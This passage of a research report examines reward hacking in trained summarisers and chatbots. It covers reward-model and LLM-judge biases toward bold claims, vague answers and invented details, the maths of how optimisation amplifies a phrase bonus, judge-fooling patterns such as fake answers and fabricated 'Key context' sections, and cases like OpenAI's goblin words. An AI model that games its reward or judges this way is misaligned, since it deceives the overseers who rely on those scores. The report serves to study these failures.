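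The same team tested length, with less uniform results. They compared concise correct solutions to maths problems with padded ones almost three times as long. The oldest reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a long correct one. Extra phrases may therefore raise or lower a summary's score through length alone, depending on the reward model.

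### Bolder claims count for more than longer words

Prestige phrasing mixes features such as stronger claims, technical terms and elaborate vocabulary, which a scorer could treat differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these features separately in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* Their scorers were LLM judges acting as peer reviewers of full research papers, not summaries.

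The team took 120 papers with a wide range of human reviewer ratings from the submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made separate rewrites of each paper that pushed one feature of its style in opposite directions. With the originals and some rewrites that combined features, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five language models reviewed them all, and the team compared each rewrite's overall rating with the original's. The figures below are averages over both rewriters, all five reviewers and two versions of the review instructions. A rating of 6 means the paper is acceptable.

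| Feature | One direction | Change in rating | Opposite direction | Change in rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Less emphasis | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | More assertive claims | +0.19 | More cautious claims | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope | Broader framing | +0.14 | Narrower framing | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Signposted | +0.19 | Woven into the text | +0.05 | 0.14 |
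| Technical language | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More sophisticated | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The top three rows concern how strong the results sound. The last row comes close to testing fancy wording alone, and it shows almost no effect. For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them, which fits the penalty for hedging. The effects are modest on average but large enough to matter near a threshold. The share of ratings at 6 or above was 13 percentage points higher for papers that emphasised their evidence than for papers that played it down.

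If these results carry over to summaries, phrases like "robust evidence" or "the first study to" should affect a scorer's ratings more than words like "multifaceted". That would be worse for faithfulness, because strengthening a claim often makes it false, while elaborate vocabulary rarely does.

It is unclear how many of the bolder rewrites were false. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to strengthen only claims that the paper supported and to keep all reported values. Software then checked that citations, labels, equations and similar elements were still present, but not whether the prose overstated the results. The rewrites therefore fall somewhere between a change of emphasis and a stronger claim. Since all the reviewers were language models, the figures don't show whether human reviewers would have reacted less strongly to the rewrites.

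Comparing two opposite rewrites of a paper measures the effect of rewriting better than comparing either one with the original. Papers that an LLM reviewer first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average when the rewrite emphasised their evidence, while papers first rated 8 to 10 lost 0.19. Some of this would happen without any rewriting, because if ratings are noisy, an unusually low one will tend to rise the second time and an unusually high one will tend to fall. Both rewrites of a paper share the same original rating, so this effect largely cancels when they are compared.

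Changing several features together also had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the rewriters changed all six features at once in the direction shown first in the table, ratings rose by 0.20 on average, only 0.04 more than the average for changing a single feature. The rise was 0.38 with Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and 0.03 with GPT-5.5. So if ten phrases each raise a score by 0.1 on their own, a developer cannot assume that a summary with all ten will gain a full point.

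Stricter instructions did not stop the judge from rewarding style. They required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the judge not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average ratings fell by 1.36 points, but the gap for evidence framing was wider than under the standard instructions (0.72 compared with 0.46), and the gap for scope barely changed.

### Jargon and answers that sound complete

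Bharadwaj and colleagues compared scorers with people more directly. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges on 100 pairs of answers to questions for each feature. For jargon, the rewriter replaced ordinary language with technical terms. For vagueness, it turned an answer with a few specific claims into an overview that sounded comprehensive but gave little detail. Paid participants from an online panel also judged the jargon pairs, and three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which required knowledge of the field.

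People chose the answer with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models chose it in 47.5%. The reward models therefore showed no overall preference for jargon, but they did not penalise it as people did. This result differs from the team's correlations, which combined five features, including some that the reward models clearly favoured. It is reasonably consistent with the small effects of technical language and vocabulary in the study of research papers. Training a summariser against such a reward model might do little to encourage or discourage jargon.

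Vagueness produced a clearer bias. The reward models favoured the vague answer about 61% of the time, and their choice differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. The LLM judges also showed a large gap on vagueness. In one example, the question was how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that described particular methods, while the scorers favoured one that mentioned goals, data, evaluation, applications and future directions without explaining any of them.

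Both features change an answer's content as well as its style. In the paper's example of jargon, a statement that exercise helps maintain a healthy body weight becomes one that it promotes the breakdown of fat cells' stores. This adds a mechanism that the plain version didn't mention, and in a summary it would be an unsupported claim unless the source mentioned it too. A vague answer may contain nothing false, but it leaves out what the reader wanted to know. In a summary, the equivalent would be "The study explores multiple dimensions of shift work and its wider implications", which is hard to fault for accuracy but omits the result.

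### Invented details and borrowed authority

The largest effect in these audits comes from false claims. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model and one of the five in the Stanford tests. Some of the prompts asked about plausible-sounding events that never happened, so a good answer would say that the event could not be confirmed.

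For these prompts, an automated search suggested that the reward model favoured answers with a short quotation from a named official or agency, offered as evidence without a citation, which is close to an invented credential. The researchers then tested a broader version, in which a rewriter added specific, subtly false details about the event. This raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, which gives a 93% chance of winning the comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the quality judge, favoured the answers with false details in only 15.6% of pairs.

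These were chat prompts with no document attached, so the reward model could not check the claim against a source. A summarisation reward model always receives the source and might do better. Comparing supported and unsupported credentials would test this.

LLM judges also respond to signs of authority. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a research question and ten papers, and asked each model to recommend one. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, citation count and author information. The team then swapped the venues, citation counts and author information between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, though this figure probably overstates how strongly the models respond to authority.

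The models ran with their providers' default settings, which normally include some randomness, so some recommendations might have changed if the test were repeated. The shift in recommendations between tiers is better evidence. Papers from the top tier received 52.1% of recommendations with their real information and 32.5% after the swap. Papers from the lowest tier, which were given false prestige, rose from 11.8% to only 20.2%, about their share of the candidates.

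In another condition, the team gave middling papers false but impressive venues, authors and citation counts. On average, models recommended these papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5, a small open model, picked the boosted papers 1.43 times as often as expected by chance, whereas the strongest models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked them slightly less often than chance.

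The altered information was all false, but the models could not have detected this, and a venue is some evidence of a paper's quality. Jinadu and colleagues count the models' response to this information as a bias because the user asked for the paper that best addressed the question. Such a response is harder to defend in summarisation, because a summary has to stay faithful to its source.

In their study, the judges' explanations also proved an unreliable way to audit what influenced their choices. With neutral instructions, 31.6% of the explanations mentioned a sign of authority, and swapping the information changed 44.2% of recommendations. When the instructions told the models to consider only the abstract, the mentions fell to 7.6%, but the swap still changed 31.4% of recommendations. Scoring counterfactual pairs avoids this problem because it relies only on the choices.

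*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) describes a benchmark that varies the credential more finely, using citations to 480 venues in four tiers of prestige. Some of the cited papers do not exist, and the citation is placed before, inside or after a claim. One could test a summarisation reward model similarly by adding "published in" and a journal's name to summaries of sources that mention no journal, then checking whether the score rises more for journals with stronger reputations.

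### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

All these tests need someone to choose the phrase first. Wang and colleagues tried to automate that choice as well. They define a bias using two quantities. R(A) is the average amount by which adding a feature A raises the reward model's score, and J(A) is how often an LLM judge favours the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A feature is a bias if

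R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

so the reward model must favour it while the judge disfavours it.

The search starts with answers from several language models and the scores those answers received. An LLM reads them and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring answers, such as a certain type of opening sentence. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the researchers measure R(A) and J(A). An LLM suggests variations on the most promising features, and the process repeats. The researchers test the final candidates again with rewriters from three companies, so that they are less likely to mistake a quirk of one rewriter for a bias of the reward model.

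The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new data. One odd bias was that answers about politics scored higher with triple spaces between words. The search found this by accident. An early candidate was spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised, and the LLM's variations on that idea led to repeated words and then to extra spaces. The main argument for searching automatically is that it can find biases that a person listing suspicious phrases would not think of.

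The reward model's preferences varied with the type of request. In a broad mix of prompts, it favoured only one of seven kinds of formatting, bold text, but when users asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model favours prestige phrasing in summaries should therefore run the search on summaries. The search is also poor at proposing features that are missing from the sampled answers. If the supervised summariser never writes "landmark", the search may never propose it, even if the reward model would score it highly.

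The definition misses biases that the reward model and the LLM judge share. If both favour "notably", then J(A) is above 0.5 and the word does not count as a bias. Shared preferences are quite likely, because the judge learned from much the same kind of text and feedback as the reward model. This is less of a problem for false claims, because a capable judge can recognise many of them as wrong. The search for biases towards decorative phrases needs human judges, or at least a judge with different preferences.

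*One Bias After Another* also tested, without a judge, whether reward models score text higher or lower when it is typical of a particular language model. The researchers measured how typical each of 4,800 chatbot answers was of each of ten language models by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under the others. The correlations with reward scores were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Words like "underscore" help make a model's text recognisable, so a reward model could favour them as part of a familiar style even if adding any one of them to a summary barely changed its score.

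## How optimisation turns a small bonus into a habit

A reward model can give a bonus to a phrase that the supervised summariser seldom writes. Optimisation then makes the phrase more common. How common it becomes depends mainly on the size of the bonus, the strength of the optimisation and how often the summariser used the phrase to begin with.

### The policy that training aims for

The KL-penalised objective has a best possible solution that one can write down exactly. Written out for a single source x, the objective is

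Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − λ ln(π(y|x) / π_sft(y|x))]

where the sum runs over all possible summaries y. Now take each summary's probability under the supervised summariser, multiply it by exp(r/λ), and divide by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_sft(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = λ ln(π*(y|x)/π_sft(y|x)) + λ ln Z(x). Substituting this for r in the first formula turns it into

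λ ln Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, proves the result this way, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's outputs, derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

Researchers call this exponential tilting. It moves probability towards summaries with high scores, and a smaller λ moves more of it. Suppose a phrase adds Δ to the score whatever else the summary says, and summaries with the phrase otherwise score like those without it. Adding up the probabilities of the two groups then gives a simple rule for the odds of seeing the phrase, meaning the share of summaries with it divided by the share without it:

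new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/λ)

### From 1% of summaries to 55%

Juzek and Ward measured a 52.4% preference for abstracts rich in suspect words, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.096. The table shows how a bonus of that size would affect a single phrase from two starting rates.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | If 1% of summaries had it | If 0.1% had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
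| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% | 0.68% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.01 | about 14,900 | 99% | 94% |

Halving λ squares the multiplier, so the rates climb steeply down the table. A larger bonus has the same effect as a smaller λ. At λ = 0.05, the setting Stiennon and colleagues used, the 0.49-point bonus for "notably" in the earlier invented example would raise the share of summaries containing the word from 1% to more than 99%.

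Developers sometimes train a policy, make the result the new reference for the KL penalty, and train again, which can compound the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds against the same reward have the same optimum as one round with λ divided by k. Three rounds at λ = 0.05 would raise the phrase's frequency from 1% to 6.5%, then 32%, then 76%. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar reward model scores, but the repeated rounds gave a much better true reward, so methods with the same optimum can still produce different results in training.

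These percentages come from an idealised calculation, which assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over summaries, that the bonus never varies, and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. The last assumption is the least realistic when λ is small. Suppose the rest of the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. At λ = 0.05, the optimum would then score 20 points above the supervised summariser, with a KL divergence from it of 200 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Training normally stops far short of that. A policy tilted only 10 nats from the supervised summariser has an effective λ of about 0.22 and would use the phrase in 1.5% of its summaries.

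Training may not shift a neural network evenly towards everything the reward model favours, however. The model can open every summary with "Notably", but improving coverage requires different changes for each source, so the phrase could spread faster than the rest of the score improves. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that among models trained directly on preference pairs, those with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

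A habit of this kind also adds little divergence from the supervised summariser. If a policy writes the phrase in 55% of summaries instead of 1% and is otherwise identical, the divergence is only 1.9 nats.

### When the phrase comes with better or worse summaries

The odds rule fails if summaries with the phrase differ from the others in ways that also affect the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for this case. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the formula holds for any feature that an output either has or lacks. At the optimum, the share of outputs with the feature changes by

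p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share at the start, m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) among outputs with the feature, and m₀ is the average among outputs without it. The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

With weak optimisation, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose every summary without "peer-reviewed" scores 0. Of those with it, nine in ten score −0.2 and one in ten scores 1, for an average of −0.08. The phrase becomes rarer under weaker optimisation (λ = 2) but more common under stronger optimisation (λ = 0.5), because the few high-scoring summaries then outweigh the rest. A test that adds a phrase and reports only the average change in score would miss this effect, because it leaves out the spread of the changes.

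Shapira and colleagues tested the weaker, average-based version on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team then applied best-of-n to a model's ordinary answers, increasing n raised sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and lowered it on the others. If phrases in summaries behave the same way, "robust" could become more common in summaries of one kind of source and rarer in summaries of another, even though its average bonus is zero.

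### Choosing the best of 64 summaries

In best-of-n, a phrase's starting rate limits how often it can appear in the chosen summaries. If 1% of the supervised summariser's outputs contain a phrase, the chance that at least one of 64 samples contains it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. The phrase can therefore appear in at most about 47% of the chosen summaries, and it reaches that rate only if its bonus outweighs every other difference in score.

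A small bonus leaves the phrase's frequency far below the ceiling. If the rest of the score again has a standard deviation of one point, a bonus of 0.096 points raises the share of selected summaries containing the phrase from 1% to about 1.25%. A bonus of 2.5 points, about what Skywork-V2-8B gave to invented details in chat answers, would raise it to roughly 30%. Drawing 512 summaries raises the ceiling to 99%, but with the small bonus the phrase would still appear in only about 1.3% of selected summaries.

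Best-of-n also leaves the summariser unchanged, so the phrase's rate starts again at 1% for each new source. In reinforcement learning, each update raises the rate from which the next one starts. The log-odds of the phrase can therefore rise steadily while the share of summaries containing it barely changes. Going from 0.01% to 1% takes about as much optimisation as going from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. A developer who counts phrases in a small sample would find almost none during the first stage.

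### Which phrase the policy finds first

Reinforcement learning can reward a phrase only after the policy has written it. If GRPO samples a group of eight summaries per source, a phrase that appears in 1% of summaries turns up in about 8% of groups, while one that appears in 1 in 10,000 summaries turns up in fewer than 1 group in 1,000. Even a large bonus for the rarer phrase may have no effect on the policy for a long time.

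In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this idea to predict reward hacking before training begins. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, and its only reward was the verdict of an LLM judge that compared its answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer. The study included 14 such patterns, among them a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", and a claim that the writer's advanced algorithms had shown the answer to be correct.

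A pattern's exposure is the policy's rate of producing it times the judge's rate of wrongly accepting it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewards for that pattern per step at the start of training.

The untrained policy hardly ever produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven different judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong but accepted outputs of that kind were up by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row, which happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had ranked highest by exposure. It had ranked highest by the judge's acceptance rate alone in 6 of them, and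 by the policy's production rate alone in 2.

Six further runs show why both factors matter. In each, the team planted only two patterns, one favoured by each factor. In one run, the policy produced the claim about advanced algorithms 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The other pattern, a statement that the answer was correct with a promise of a proof by theorems, had a higher acceptance rate (90%), but the policy produced it only 0.6% of the time. The first pattern won, and exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs. When the researchers blocked one pattern and used exposure to predict its replacement, they were right in three cases out of four.

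Exposure predicts only which pattern dominates first. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, it scores only slightly above the group's average, and a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can gain on it. A summariser might similarly start with a common phrase such as "Overall" and later switch to a rarer one with a larger bonus.

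Exploitation happened only on hard problems, those that the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This follows from how GRPO scales rewards. When a share q of the eight responses in a group earns the reward, each rewarded response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The exploitable judges accepted about 20% of early responses on hard problems, which gives an accepted response an advantage near 1.9. They accepted about 64% on easy problems, where the advantage is 0.7. A successful trick was therefore reinforced about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem, where the response using it was often the only one in its group to receive a reward.

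Summaries have no such pass mark, but the same scaling makes a similar effect likely. If the summaries' scores have a standard deviation of one point, a 0.1-point bonus is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the same bonus is half of it. Phrasing would then matter most for sources whose sampled summaries are similar in quality, though nobody appears to have tested this.

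The study's setup differs from summarisation in other ways. It used a small policy and a maths task, and the researchers planted the patterns themselves, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Those patterns were crude substitutes for an answer, whereas a prestige phrase can appear in a good summary, so the policy can use it without giving up the task.

### Adding a known bonus to a judge

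Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match to a phrase bonus in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to an LLM judge's score whenever an output had a chosen feature: specific words, words of blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. They recorded the original score separately, so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on instruction following and health questions, with one feature per run.

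Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy began exploiting the bonus for specific words at about step 116 in instruction following and step 91 in health, but didn't exploit the bonus for self-praise until about steps 478 and 460. Wang and colleagues relate the delay to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. Outputs with the rewarded words were about as likely to succeed at the task as outputs without them, whereas outputs with self-praise had about half the odds of success of those without it. Learning the task therefore discouraged self-praise until the policy had found its bonus often enough. By this reasoning, phrases that already appear in good summaries should spread early, and confounded preference data gives a bonus to these same phrases.

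After hacking began, the feature's rate usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was a strict layout that the model had difficulty producing even when asked, whereas it produced the rewarded words every time it was asked. The two runs without hacking involved features that were rare in their task, and the team suspects that the policy needed more time to find them.

Rewarding the words also made the model somewhat less capable. On a test of instruction following, the model trained with the word bonus scored 27.3, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus. On the health benchmark, the scores were 44.4 and 47.4. The bonus was large, given that the team counted an original score above 0.5 as success. A bonus of 0.1 might have lowered the scores less.

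### When a higher score stops meaning a better output

The standard measurements of overoptimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before quality falls. Human ratings of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3-style policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. The prompts covered many kinds of instruction, not only summarisation.

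The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score. The constant α describes the early improvement, and β how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n gain peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

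For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to achieve the same gain, so KL figures are not comparable between the two methods. Adding a favoured phrase is a small, well-aimed change, the kind that Gao and colleagues also note can alter behaviour considerably with little KL divergence.

They suggest that two problems shape the curves. If the reward model's score is partly noise, or depends on a feature that merely accompanies quality, some of the optimisation is wasted and the gold score rises more slowly than expected. Adding "notably" to every summary would mostly have this effect. If the policy moves on to outputs unlike any in the preference data, the reward model's score can stop tracking quality, and the gold score falls. Packing one sentence with prestige words could cause such a fall.

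The gold score comes from a model trained on people's choices, so if those people liked authoritative wording, the gold model probably scores it higher too. Adding phrases like "landmark studies" would then raise the gold score and count as real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. For prestige phrasing, actual quality could start to fall before the gold score does.

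Later work has extended these curves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

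√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence in nats. The reasoning is that M comparisons reveal something about at most 2M outputs, and the best of that many random draws is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. Optimising beyond that point has no more information to use.

Their experiments support the part of the theory about data. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, at most about 12 nats of optimisation would be useful under the theory. This limit is rough because the theory assumes the quality of each output is unrelated to that of any other, while a real reward model generalises between them. Still, it suggests that collecting more labels is a slow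 way to make strong optimisation safe, because ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 2.3 nats.

### Goblins at OpenAI

The clearest public case of a reward spreading particular words comes from a deployed chatbot. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The rise did not alarm OpenAI at first, but the creatures became more common with later models.

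OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI's account does not give the size of the bonus, so readers cannot check it against the tilting formula.

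The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. During training, the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. This wouldn't happen in the idealised optimum, which adjusts the responses to each prompt separately and would leave those without the reward unchanged. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a summariser rewarded for writing "robust evidence" about medical papers could begin to use the phrase in summaries of council minutes.

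OpenAI thinks that reused training data helped "goblin" and "gremlin" spread. Developers often fine-tune new models on outputs from earlier ones, and the company found many examples containing these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If a supervised summariser learns from outputs that overuse a phrase, it already uses the phrase more often when the next round of optimisation begins. The KL penalty then no longer discourages the phrase much, because the reference model uses it often too.

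OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 although it never had the personality. This account is OpenAI's own and includes no experiment that retrains a model without the reward. Still, the direct comparison of scores and the parallel rise during training make the reward a convincing explanation. Goblins are also easy to notice, whereas an equal increase in "notably" could pass for ordinary good style.

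### An answer format that fooled a judge

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found another case by accident while comparing mixtures of rewards for four language models across 16 training runs. One run used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions, with GPT-4o's verdict on whether each answer matched the correct one as the reward. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

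The model had adopted a format with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", but it had not learned the answers. In a check on 150 of those questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's responses correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Five repeat gradings of the same responses varied by less than one percentage point on average. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so much lower than the peak during training.

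To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add this kind of structure to other models' responses without changing their answers, then graded them again. The share graded "correct" rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, or by 12 to 17 when a second model did the reformatting. Reformatting the hacked model's responses lowered their share by a few points in three of the four tests, as one would expect if they already had the format the judge scored highest, but raised it by 10 points in the other.

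The reformatting test depends on the rewriters not changing the answers themselves, and a strong model might correct a wrong one. Su also describes many of the "Key context" sections in the hacked responses as fabricated, so those responses differed in more than layout. In a summary, a section like that would look thorough and could contain material that isn't in the source.

None of the other 15 runs developed the format, although GPT-4o would presumably have rewarded it in any run with the same judge. This fits the idea that a policy must happen to produce a pattern often enough before training can reinforce it. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt and saw no further hacking in many more runs. The new prompt may have helped, but only one of the original 16 runs showed hacking, so chance could explain some of the difference.

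## What trained summarisers write when the reward is overoptimised

Several teams have trained summarisers against a reward and published samples or measurements of the results. The summarisers copied from the source, repeated stock phrases, left material out and, in one case, added sentences that seem aimed at the scorer. Words like "landmark" and "robust" hardly feature in the published results. Commercial chatbots do overstate research findings when they summarise them, but nobody appears to have shown that a reward causes this.

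### Copying whole sentences

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers picked the best of four summaries, and the team kept retraining the reward model as the policy changed. The policy started as GPT-2 without any training on human-written summaries. After 60,000 labels, it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

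The policy copied the first three words of 28.3% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of those that began with a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". Plain GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the policy may have learned from the reward to copy, but not which text to copy.

The team also ran the same training on a policy that had first learned from human-written summaries. This version copied far less and made many more mistakes. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each version against their sources.

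| Policy | Reddit: whole sentences copied | Reddit: accurate summaries | News: whole sentences copied | News: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training first | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |

Copying probably earned high scores because it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. On each dataset, only 6 of 30 summaries by plain GPT-2 were accurate, so a copied sentence would often have been the best of the four summaries. Labellers preferred the copying policy to the more original one on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

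Before reinforcement learning, the two versions copied about equally often, at least by one measure. Plain GPT-2 reproduced the first three words of 10.4% of news articles, and the supervised summariser did so for 9.4%. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 77.6% for the version that began as plain GPT-2 and 16.6% for the one that began as the supervised summariser. The increases differed perhaps because the supervised summariser could already write accurate, paraphrased news summaries more often.

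A summariser that exploits the reward by copying from the source can produce a summary that is faithful but poor. The source supports a copied sentence almost by definition, so the sentence will pass a faithfulness check. But a sentence copied from the introduction to the nurse survey could be accurate and still leave out the result. A developer who looked only for false claims would miss this kind of reward hacking.

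### Did the labellers take a shortcut?

Ziegler and colleagues were worried by how much their labellers liked copied text. The labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries on 55% of posts and 60% of articles. The team suspected that some labellers were checking whether a summary copied the source, which is much quicker than judging whether it is good. If so, the policy had learned to pass that quicker check.

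Later results from Stiennon and colleagues support this suspicion for Reddit posts but not for news. Their labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers reviewed these judgements and generally agreed with them. News articles usually put the main facts first, and the human-written summaries in this dataset are often weak, so the preference may have been sound.

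On Reddit posts, however, copying the opening did badly with Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, whom the team trained and monitored closely. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred the opening to the writer's own summary 97% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues filtered the posts for quality and kept only those with short human-written summaries. But such a large reversal suggests that the earlier labellers rewarded copying for its own sake.

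### Twice the length and twice the copying

Better labels did not remove the problem entirely. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google, 2023) trained a policy on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, using the average score of five reward models. The summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source. In the preference data, the summaries labellers chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected and copied only slightly more. The policy took both length and copying far beyond anything the labellers had seen, and averaging did not prevent this because all five reward models had the same bias.

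These figures are better evidence that the summaries grew longer than that they copied more. A summary twice as long can match more of the source even if the share of copied text stays the same. The team also used a weaker KL penalty for these measurements than Stiennon and colleagues did, with a coefficient of 0.01 rather than 0.05. The summaries would probably have changed less under a stronger penalty.

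Training can make a stylistic feature more common even when the preference data shows no obvious preference for it. In the data for a chatbot that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training, roughly half of the chatbot's answers contained one. The reward models may have associated lists with something else that raters liked, such as thoroughness. Prestige phrasing could spread in the same way, so finding "robust" equally often in chosen and rejected summaries does not prove that the word has no effect on the reward model's scores.

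### Stock phrases in overoptimised summaries

The clearest example of a summariser learning set phrases comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who deliberately pushed training too far. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they tended to prefer the ones with lower scores. The team plotted this decline without stating exactly where it began. They saw a similar decline when they optimised for ROUGE.

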